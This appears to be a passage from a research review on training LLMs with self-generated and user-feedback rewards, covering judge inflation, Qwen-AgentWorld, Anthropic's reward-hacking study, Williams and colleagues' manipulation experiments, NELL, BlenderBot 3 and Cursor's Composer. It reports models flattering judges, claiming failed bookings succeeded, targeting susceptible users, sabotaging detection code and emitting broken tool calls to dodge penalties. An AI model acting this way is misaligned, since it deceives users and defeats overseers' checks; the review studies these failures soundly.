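Accuracy was this low because Zhou had told the policy to answer without reasoning first, to leave room for error. This makes the headline figure unrepresentative. When the policy could reason, it was right 84 per cent of the time on a harder set of problems, and the pass rate ended only about 9 points above its accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, where the model was already right 89 per cent of the time, there was no inflation. Zhou presents this pattern as a bound: the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 minus accuracy. The bound holds for any judge, because no pass rate exceeds 100 per cent, but it does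 show that the pass rate can be most inflated on hard queries, where accuracy is lowest.

The flat accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Training on true answers raised accuracy by only about three points, so this recipe could improve the policy only slightly under any reward. What happened to the judge is more informative. Zhou used other models, which the policy had not been trained against, to grade the policy's wrong answers before and after training.

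| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Training against the unanimous panel made matters worse. In the run shown in the table, the panel accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers at the start and 73 per cent at the end, while a larger judge not used in training went from 56 to 85 per cent. Averaged over three runs, the panel's final rate was 65 per cent. The policy had found errors that look right to language models in general, as the mistakes shared between judges would suggest.

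The inflation doesn't happen every time. When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs that differed only in their random seed. If an operator tries such a loop once and sees no inflation, that could be due to chance.

Selection can produce the same effect without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then pick the one it rated best. The model's estimate of the pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points for a single program and by 59 points for the best-rated of 16. The best-rated programs passed the hidden tests 29 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for programs chosen at random. Sampling more answers and keeping the best-rated one, which is the basic recipe for sharpening, raised the model's grades far more than it improved the programs.

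### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer before deciding didn't help much, and after training it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2 per cent. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. It appears that a model that starts from someone else's answer tends to reach the same answer and justify it.

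A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only matching answers can pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. Zhou's judge solved 93 per cent of the problems by itself, which puts the limit at about 7 per cent. When Zhou used this stricter verdict as the reward, the judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers the policy produced across three runs.

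Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading takes little extra work and is probably worth doing wherever answers can be compared. The experiment overstates how much this would help in a product, though. The policy and the judge were the same model, but the policy answered without reasoning and was right a fifth of the time, while the judge could work the problem out. In a product, the model would already be reasoning when it answered, so the judge, with the same weights, would get most of the same queries wrong. On the coding problems, making the judge commit first helped a model with 8 billion parameters and harmed one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

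The stricter reward also did not make the policy more accurate. Zhou says it stops the loop from rewarding convincing mistakes but doesn't teach the policy anything new. It works only when a program can match the final answer, and avoiding that restriction was the original appeal of having the model grade itself.

### Puzzles that are easy to check

In some tasks, a judge can check an answer without solving the problem. In Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. Making 54 from 4, 6, 8 and 20 takes some trial and error, but anyone shown (20 − 8) × 4 + 6 can confirm it in seconds.

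He and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 of these puzzles. Each model wrote a solution and then judged it right or wrong in a separate prompt, and that verdict became the reward. For comparison, they trained with a confidence reward and with a reward from a program that determined whether each solution was right.

Around step 200, the share of rewards that matched the truth dropped. He and colleagues interpret this as the policy trying to exploit the checker. In the voting experiments, a similar drop came at the start of the collapse, but here the share recovered and settled above one half. The true success rate rose throughout, and both models finished well ahead of those trained on confidence.

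The likely reason is that an exploit in Countdown doesn't last long. A false solution can look plausible, but the checker only has to add and multiply to test it, and the policy loses no reward by giving a better answer instead. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics problems, a judge that looks at a finished answer without solving the problem again has very little evidence of whether the answer is right.

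"Above one half" is still a low bar, and the policy could find a kind of wrong solution that always passes. The runs also ended after 500 to 600 steps, and some runs with other self-generated rewards lasted longer than that before they collapsed. The experiment therefore shows recovery from one attempt at exploitation, but not what would happen in a loop that runs indefinitely. The results also depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. Models already trained to follow instructions started higher and were less sensitive to the wording of the checking prompt.

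### Gaming the judge in larger training runs

These are experiments designed to look for trouble. Developers also run into it when they are trying to build something else.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to imitate the environments in which agents work. Given a command, for example, the model predicts what a computer terminal would print. An LLM judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. The model learned to insert remarks into its predictions saying that everything had gone well, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised the ratings without making the predictions more faithful.

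For some of the training data, the team used programs that tested a prediction and returned right or wrong, which praise could not affect. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever the output was fully determined, so praise there earned no reward. They also removed the policy's reasoning and passed only the prediction to the judge. They report that training with the judge and the programs together was stable.

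The programs made up a small share of the reward, since the team combined ratings and programs at a ratio of nine to one on a 25-point scale. If that ratio applies within each answer's reward, passing the program is worth 2.5 points. A policy could earn as much by raising the judge's average rating by a little under 0.6 out of 5. The check makes flattery less rewarding but doesn't rule it out, so the other measures probably did much to limit it.

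A model trained to be a better judge can also earn rewards without judging well. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique and name the better one. Rewarding only the final choice isn't enough, because with two options a model can often be right for bad reasons. They found flawed critiques in 26 per cent of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent by a smaller open model.

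The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled those written by people. When the reward counted how many of the human critic's points the model had covered, the model learned to write very many criticisms, and its results on other tests got worse. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat the same criticism. Its reward for critiques rose, while it chose the better answer less often. The researchers fixed this by having the scoring model check for repetition first.

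The developers noticed the problem because they were also tracking how often the model picked the answer that people preferred, and that rate fell. Each of these repairs came after somebody had read the outputs and recognised the trick, and a rule against repetition doesn't prevent other tricks.

### Whether cheating spreads

In the experiments described so far, the harm stayed within the task, where models produced bad summaries, wrong sums and flattering terminal output. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere.

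Researchers gave a pretrained model information on how to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models and where those methods worked. As expected, the model learned to make the tests pass without doing the work. At about the same point, it began to do worse on tests of different behaviour. It reasoned about deceiving its developers and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. It also tried to sabotage code for research into detecting reward hacking in 12 per cent of the cases where it was asked to work on that code.

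Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing an updated model mainly by talking to it could miss the problem.

The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It then cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. Their explanation is that a model learns to be the sort of system that breaks its instructions when it cheats against them, but not when it cheats with permission. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did safety training on a wider range of situations.

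The experiment made cheating easy by supplying the tricks and using tasks where they worked, so the 12 per cent is not an estimate of how often a deployed system would do this. The rewards also came from test programs, and flattering an LLM judge may or may not have the same effect. A policy that drifts towards convincing errors, as Zhou's did, might not represent what it is doing as cheating. Inoculation prompting leaves a practical problem for a loop's operator, because it doesn't stop the cheating and users would still receive code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

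## Experiments that use users' reactions as the score

When a model grades its own answers, no new facts enter the loop. A user's next message comes from outside and can add some. For example, someone who replies "You left out the first day" may well be looking at a calendar. But a reaction records whether the user was satisfied, which depends on what the user knows, can see and hoped to hear.

An explicit rating, such as a thumbs-down, is easy to convert into a reward but doesn't show what was wrong. Implicit signals, such as rephrasing a question or leaving, are often ambiguous because people do these things for their own reasons. A correction in words is the most informative reaction because it can identify the fault and sometimes supplies the right answer.

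Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 per cent of the messages opened a conversation, 40 per cent made a new request, and 31 per cent repeated the same request, usually with some indication of what to change. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise, so a loop that learns only from praised answers will use very few of the answers it logs.

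Praise can also be a bad guide. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, both in WildChat and in LMSYS, another public log. In the examples they read, some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

A loop also has to recognise feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn in 109 conversations by hand and tested GPT-4o-mini against those labels. The model found 36 per cent of the turns that contained feedback, and 61 per cent of the turns it flagged did contain feedback. A current model would probably do better, but the task is hard for people too, and the annotators agreed only moderately on which kind of feedback a message contained.

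### Rereading an answer with the user's reply

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (March 2026) describes a way to learn from users' replies without turning them into a score. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions it would make if it had more information.

The method resembles OpenClaw-RL's hints, but it uses the user's message as it stands. The system adds that message to the original prompt, labelled as a future message, and the model recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer. For each token,

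training signal = log (probability with the user's message ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model gave "19" a probability of 0.70 when it answered, and gives it 0.10 after reading the user's reply that it left out the first day. The signal is log(0.10 ÷ 0.70), or about −1.95, so training makes "19" less likely when someone asks again without the hint. Tokens that the reply doesn't affect get a signal near zero and stay as they were.

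This word-by-word signal is more precise than a single reward for the whole answer. In one published example, a user asked for a drafted email to be made more formal, and words in the draft such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. When the user instead asked what 27 × 4 is, the signals were close to zero for every word. OpenClaw-RL's judge would have counted that change of subject as a success and reinforced the whole email.

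The method can penalise correct answers because its signal depends on how much the user's reply changes the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose the model correctly answers 20 with a probability of 0.90, and the user's insistence on 19 lowers that probability to 0.30. The signal is then about −1.10, so training penalises the correct answer. The paper proves that, under idealised assumptions, its method maximises the hidden reward of whoever is talking to the model. It therefore favours true answers only to the extent that that person wants and recognises them.

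The main experiment trained on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat containing roughly the 3 per cent of conversations with the most feedback. A second run used the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test and how it is scored | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
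| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests (LLM judge) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing (LLM judge) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts (LLM judge) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| IFEval, following instructions (program) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning (answer key) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on selected conversations raised every score, though the gains were smaller on the two tests that don't rely on a judge. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points is about six more prompts answered correctly. With random conversations, the model followed instructions slightly better, did no better on knowledge questions and did slightly worse on difficult prompts. Even with selected conversations, the smaller Qwen3-4B lost 1.2 points on difficult prompts, though it gained 8.2 on AlpacaEval.

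Qwen's gains probably came from the users' replies and its own ability to interpret them, not from copying the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote. In a control experiment, training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

### The case against learning from chat logs

Liu and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in July 2025. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, with methods that used progressively more of what users had said. The simplest method, KTO, uses single answers marked good or bad to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The other methods trained on new answers from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, which was given either the original request alone or the request and the user's complaint.

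They then tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more detailed. GPT-4 scored the answers on both. These are the results of training on WildChat. Higher scores are better, and the two benchmarks use different scales.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
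|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Logged answers, marked good or bad by the user's reaction | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench. On WildBench, both models did best with new answers to random requests, which use nothing from users' reactions. Most of the improvement there came from the stronger model. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

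### Sorting feedback before training on it

Later systems accept that logs are noisy and differ mainly in how they separate the useful feedback from the rest.

Jin and colleagues at Meta call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). One version uses messages in which a user tries again with feedback. The model rewrites its earlier answer based on the feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. A reward model removes any rewrite it scores below the original, and another filter removes low-quality examples. The other version uses requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to each request, and the reward model picks the best and worst using a persona, a short summary of the user's tastes drawn from past conversations.

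OpenAI's o3 judged, as the user might, whether a model's answer was better than ChatGPT's original. Llama-3.1-8B won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 per cent after training on the rewrites. Ten people who compared answers also preferred the trained model in about 73 per cent of cases.

But in a control where the model wrote its new answers without seeing the users' feedback, the win rate still reached 46.3 per cent, so the feedback itself accounts for less than a third of the gain. Filtering, done largely by a reward model, mattered even more. In a separate comparison, training on rewrites raised the win rate by 23.4 points with the filters and by 2.5 points without them.

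*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a system that decides how to train on feedback by measuring how surprising it is to the model. UNO turns users' complaints into short rules, such as avoiding technical language in a news report. It discards conversations with no follow-up and those that yield no rule. It then groups similar conversations and has the model predict the rules from the query alone. If the predictions are close to what users asked for, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model, to write better answers directly. If they are far off, the feedback may be knowledge the model lacks or may be nonsense, and the model cannot distinguish the two. In that case, UNO trains an adapter that only suggests revisions to a draft.

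The argument for this rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Let α be the share of all feedback that is good, and R the number of times likelier good feedback is than bad to land close to the model's prediction. Then

share of bad feedback among what lands close ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + α × R)

With α = 0.5 and R = 10, at most 17 per cent of the accepted feedback is bad. This bound depends on R being large, meaning that bad feedback seldom matches the model's predictions. If users have a misconception that the model also reproduces, their bad feedback would match those predictions. The rule also favours feedback close to what the model would have predicted, which adds the least new information.

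On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 0.8 to 3.9 points on four groups of tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained another model, phi-4, on the same data. Plain DPO lowered its score on one group from 46.5 to 32.6, whereas UNO raised it to 52.6, so sorting seems to have prevented a large drop. They report that UNO also beat the other methods on real conversations.

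*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a system that separates the kinds of feedback a single message can contain. Suppose a user writes: "You left out the first day. A small calendar would help. And can you draft an invoice?" SLIFT would label the correction a Fix, because any valid answer has to include the first day. The calendar would be a Spec, an optional refinement that suits only some requests. The invoice would be a Null, because it is a new request unrelated to the answer.

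SLIFT uses only the parts of a message labelled Fixes to train the model's default behaviour, by self-distillation. It discards the Nulls and uses the Specs to train a second adapter, which reads each draft answer and either leaves it alone or recommends a change. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19 per cent of the parts as Fixes, 43 per cent as Specs and 38 per cent as Nulls.

On MemoryBench, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation from whole messages reached only 49.6. (Scores aren't comparable between the two MemoryBench experiments, because the untrained Qwen3-8B scores differently in each.) Real conversations yielded smaller gains, with Mistral's Ministral3-14B improving by 3.8 points on IFEval and not at all on MMLU-Pro. Its win rate against the logged answers, as scored by a reward model, rose by about one point.

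Much of the benefit came from training examples in which the second adapter should leave the draft alone. Without them, the IFEval score was 57.6, well below the untrained model's score of about 65.9. SLIFT doesn't check whether a user's correction is true. The original model does the labelling, so a false but plausible correction can become a Fix.

### How much of the noise problem remains

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote their September 2026 paper partly as a reply to Liu and colleagues. They argue that the evaluation was at fault because LLM judges often overlook repairs that were possible only with feedback. This could explain an earlier result on LMSYS conversations, where a reward model preferred GPT-4o-mini's feedback-based answers to its fresh ones in only 19 per cent of comparisons, but in 48 per cent when the reward model could see the feedback. The same bias may have lowered the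 WildBench scores, which also came from a judge.

The reply settles only part of the dispute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that feedback helps a model repair the answer it refers to. For a loop to work, training on one user's complaint must improve the answers to other people's questions, which is harder. The best evidence for that comes from tests without a judge, where the gains from real logs are modest. IFEval scores rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points in the self-distillation experiments and by 3.8 points when Ministral3-14B was trained with SLIFT, while MMLU-Pro scores hardly changed.

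The two sides also agree more than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, that feedback is useful, but it shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. The model accepted only 47.9 per cent of the feedback, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of its verdicts in a sample. Li and colleagues instead tested whether feedback was relevant, specific and possible to act on, and found fully usable feedback in 50.4 per cent of real tasks. An operator should probably expect to discard about half of user feedback.

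Clear gains in accuracy have come from feedback that was known to be right. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked the wrong step. A simulated user then pointed to that step without correcting it, and the model rewrote the solution. Training on these rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. The experiment shows that a model can learn a lot from being told only which step is wrong. But the simulated user relied on the annotators' marks, and an ordinary user who has asked for help with a problem may not be able to find the faulty step.

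### When approval rewards manipulation

Users can be mistaken or hard to interpret, but a policy can also learn to influence them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers used KTO to train the model on these ratings, and the updated model talked to the users in the next round.

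There were four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in all. In the first, users wanted support for a harmful habit and rewarded the model for giving it. In the second, they were undecided about taking a harmful step for the first time. In the third, they asked political questions that revealed their own views. In the fourth, they wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and they couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the model mentioned it.

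Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as though it had never tried. It also learned to encourage harmful habits, to leave out the risks when a user was undecided, and to agree with even extreme political views. Even a sensible user will thank the model for saying a booking went through if they can't see that it failed.

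Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about harmful habits more realistic by having only some users reward the model for encouraging the habit. Even when these susceptible users made up just 2 per cent of all users, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

So small a minority is enough if the model can identify its members from the conversation. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer earns +1 from them and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the answer earns 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, and training suppresses it. If the conversation reveals who is susceptible, the answer earns +1 on average from those users, and training reinforces it for them alone. Overall satisfaction then rises. A test on 100 random users would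 include about two susceptible ones on average, and none about 13 per cent of the time.

A persona built from someone's past conversations helps a model suit that person's tastes, as in RLHI, but it could also contain the cues that identify a susceptible user. Jin and colleagues didn't report that their model targeted such users, and it had no live users to influence during training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Having an LLM judge remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The judge removes only the manipulation it recognises, so the kinds it misses stay in the training data and still earn a thumbs-up.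 The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

These results come from a small, old model and users whom the researchers scripted to reward harm. The researchers concede that the conversations with undecided users were unrealistic. The experiment can't show how common users who reward harm are, but it gives good reason to think that training will lead a model to find them if they exist. Hostile users can also deliberately plant content in a model through their ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that its method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

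### Fixed logs, simulated users and live loops

Most of the encouraging results come from fixed logs, in which the users' replies are already written. WildChat users were reacting to ChatGPT and never saw answers from the models that later trained on their messages. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama while keeping the users' messages, so a complaint in their data may concern a fault that the new answer doesn't have. A policy trained on a fixed log also can't lie to users and learn from their reactions, so the absence of manipulation in these experiments is weak evidence that a live loop would avoid it.

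Simulated users do react to the current model, but they give better feedback than real users. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0 per cent of the simulated tasks, nearly twice the rate in real ones. This probably helps explain why SLIFT gained so much more on MemoryBench. The simulator may also have the same preferences as the evaluator. In one self-distillation experiment, Qwen3-8B both played a user who liked short, casual answers and judged the comparisons. After 200 interactions, the adapted model beat its original version in over 95 per cent of them.

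UNO and SLIFT both went through the test that comes closest to a live loop. The researchers trained a model on half of the data, had it answer the other half's queries for simulated users, and trained it again on the new feedback. After the second round, scores rose on most tasks for UNO and on average for SLIFT. But two rounds are too few to detect slow failures like those in the majority-vote experiments, where performance often matched that of training on true answers for hundreds of steps before it collapsed.

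Real users would also change their behavior as the loop ran. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know the model learns from it, which would help. But people can leave, and neither a fixed log nor a scripted user captures this. If the users who notice mistakes are the first to stop using a product, complaints will become rarer and the average reward will rise, even if the answers are no better.

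## What has been observed in systems that keep learning while in use

Unlike fixed logs or scripted users, a live loop can show how real people react to a model that is changing in response to them. Few operators have publicly described one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, notes that developers in that field still mostly extract user feedback from old logs and save it for a later round of training. This section covers the exceptions, along with two older systems that ran into similar problems before ChatGPT existed.

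### NELL and the internet cookies

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), built at Carnegie Mellon University, started reading the web in January 2010 and ran continuously for years. It collected facts and sorted them into 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. People supplied 10 to 15 examples of each category and relation.

Four programs then proposed new facts. One looked for telltale phrases such as "mayor of X", another mined lists and tables, a third used the form of the words, and the last inferred facts from other facts. NELL accepted a fact if one program was more than 90 per cent confident of it or if several programs proposed it, then retrained the programs on the accepted facts. Much of the checking thus came from agreement between NELL's own parts, similar to later majority-vote training.

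*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) covers NELL's first 67 days, in which it completed 66 rounds and accepted 242,453 facts. People judged a random sample of 100 facts from each third of the run.

| Rounds | Facts accepted | Share of the sample that was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

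With samples of 100, each percentage could be off by up to ten points or so, but the fall is far too large to be chance. Part of it occurs because the easiest facts come first. Carlson and colleagues also found mistakes that led to more mistakes. NELL had correctly accepted "cookies" as a baked good. From text about web browsers, it then learned that "are enabled in" is a phrase that follows baked goods, and it proposed "persistent cookies" as another baked good. The program that classified phrases by the form of their words gave the same result, because the phrase ended in "cookies". The design relied on the programs making different errors, but in this case they made the same one.

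The loss of accuracy varied by category. Record labels were correct in every sample, while the accuracy of card games fell from 40 per cent to 20 and then to zero. NELL accepted more than twice as many card games in the last third of the run as in the first two thirds together, and much of the error came from casino spam.

At first, people did little more than approve the rules NELL had learned for inferring facts. After six months, about a quarter of the categories and relations lagged well behind the rest, according to a *New York Times* report reposted by the blog Moral Machines (2010). Researchers then began reviewing each category and relation for about five minutes every two weeks, correcting blatant errors. Carnegie Mellon's web page *NELL* gives a lower figure of a few minutes' work for the team every two weeks. Five minutes for each of the original 178 categories and relations would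 take almost 15 hours.

In *Never-Ending Learning*, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2018) tested versions of NELL from 12 points in its history up to November 2016 and found that its most confident new claims became more accurate over time. They left out every item that people had corrected, so the improvement went beyond those corrections. But people had supplied 85,088 corrections over the first 802 rounds, and the researchers had added new learning tasks by hand, so nobody knows how NELL would have done without help. Even with this help, NELL kept labeling, with high confidence, phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as positions in a sports team.

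Mitchell and colleagues also describe a way to estimate accuracy without any ground truth, which they had tested but not yet built into NELL. Suppose three programs answer the same yes-or-no questions, each does better than chance, and their errors are independent. Then for any two of them

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2 × first accuracy − 1) × (2 × second accuracy − 1)

Three programs make three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. A refined version that allowed for some shared errors estimated the accuracies to within 0.01 on average across 15 categories. The method would be very useful in a loop with several LLM judges if their errors were independent enough. Three judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time, but always wrong together, agree on everything, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100 per cent. Kohli's panel of nine, equivalent to about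 two independent votes, is close to that case.

### BlenderBot 3 and its bad-faith teachers

Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, on a public website for American adults in August 2022. Users could mark any message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses "continually" in its title to mean retraining on successive large batches of conversations, not updating after each one.

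Users of BlenderBot 3 had to agree not to provoke the bot into offensive replies, but Meta AI acknowledged in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that it had produced some within days. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months and classed 26 per cent as adversarial. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages, a cut-off they concede is rather arbitrary.

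Three crowdworkers also judged each sampled message from the bot, which gives a rare measure of how reliable users' clicks are.

| User's reaction to the message | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 70.5% |

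When the four kinds of thumbs-down are weighted by how often users gave them, crowdworkers rated about 49 per cent of the disliked messages as good. A loop that treated every thumbs-down as correct would have trained the bot away from a good message nearly half the time it acted on a complaint. A thumbs-up was weak evidence of quality, raising the chance that a message was good by seven percentage points. The crowdworkers' ratings aren't ground truth either, because their reasons for calling a message bad covered nonsense, repetition, rudeness and straying from the topic, with no separate category for false statements.

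Meta AI described methods that discard suspicious feedback or give it less weight, and found that judging users by their behaviour across all their conversations worked better than standard training. For the next version, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions and crowdworkers' labels. They report that 94.4 per cent of the new model's responses were good, against 85.3 per cent for the old one. That is a large improvement from public conversations, many of them hostile, but it also relied on paid crowdworkers, who had labelled about 16,000 of the bot's messages and 7,000 of the users'.

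### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, the code-editor company, runs a much faster loop. It first trained Tab, its code-completion feature, on users' reactions, and has said little about that beyond calling it highly effective. In 2026 it extended the method to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code for a programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor uses real people because they are hard to simulate. A developer can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but not so easily the programmer, and any error in the simulation carries over into training.

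Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor's systems turn those responses into rewards and use them to update all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through several tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if it shows no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

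The speed is meant to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the reward is noisy, and the method needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor tested the result on users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. The post doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error, or specify whether the percentages are relative. If they are, a complaint rate of 10 per cent would fall to about 9.7 per cent. The biggest change was in speed, and users may well be more forgiving of the same code when it arrives sooner.

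### How Composer dodged bad scores

Cursor reports two faults in the reward used to train Composer. One involved tool calls, which are the requests Composer makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first left examples with malformed tool calls out of training, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer then learned to produce malformed calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

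The likely reason a behaviour can spread without appearing in the training data is that the probabilities of a model's possible outputs must add up to 1. On a hard task, most honest attempts score badly, so training makes them less likely and unscored outputs become more likely. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 95 per cent of the time and a broken call 5 per cent of the time. If training halves the odds of an honest attempt five times, broken calls rise to 63 per cent, even though they were never rewarded.

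Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say who noticed the problem or how. Other loops may have the same loophole. OpenClaw-RL, for instance, leaves an answer out of training if the user never replies to it.

The second fault was harder to see. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer had already asked. Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate of editing stabilised. They haven't published the new formula.

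The share of edits that users keep, one of the measures in Cursor's A/B test, can rise when a model avoids risky edits by asking questions, so a rise would not have revealed this problem. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are risky, and users keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and half of the risky ones. They keep 74 edits out of 100. If the model instead asks a question on half of the risky requests, users keep 64 edits out of 80. The share rises from 74 to 80 per cent, but the number of useful edits falls by ten. There's no sign that this produced Cursor's published gain, but the figure means little without the rate of editing in each test group, which Cursor's post doesn't give.

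### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in a live loop, because a model can exploit every step between the user's reaction and the reward. They also claim that hacking is harder to hide there. A model that cheats in simulated training gets a higher score, but real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so their reactions in effect report each attempted hack as a bug.

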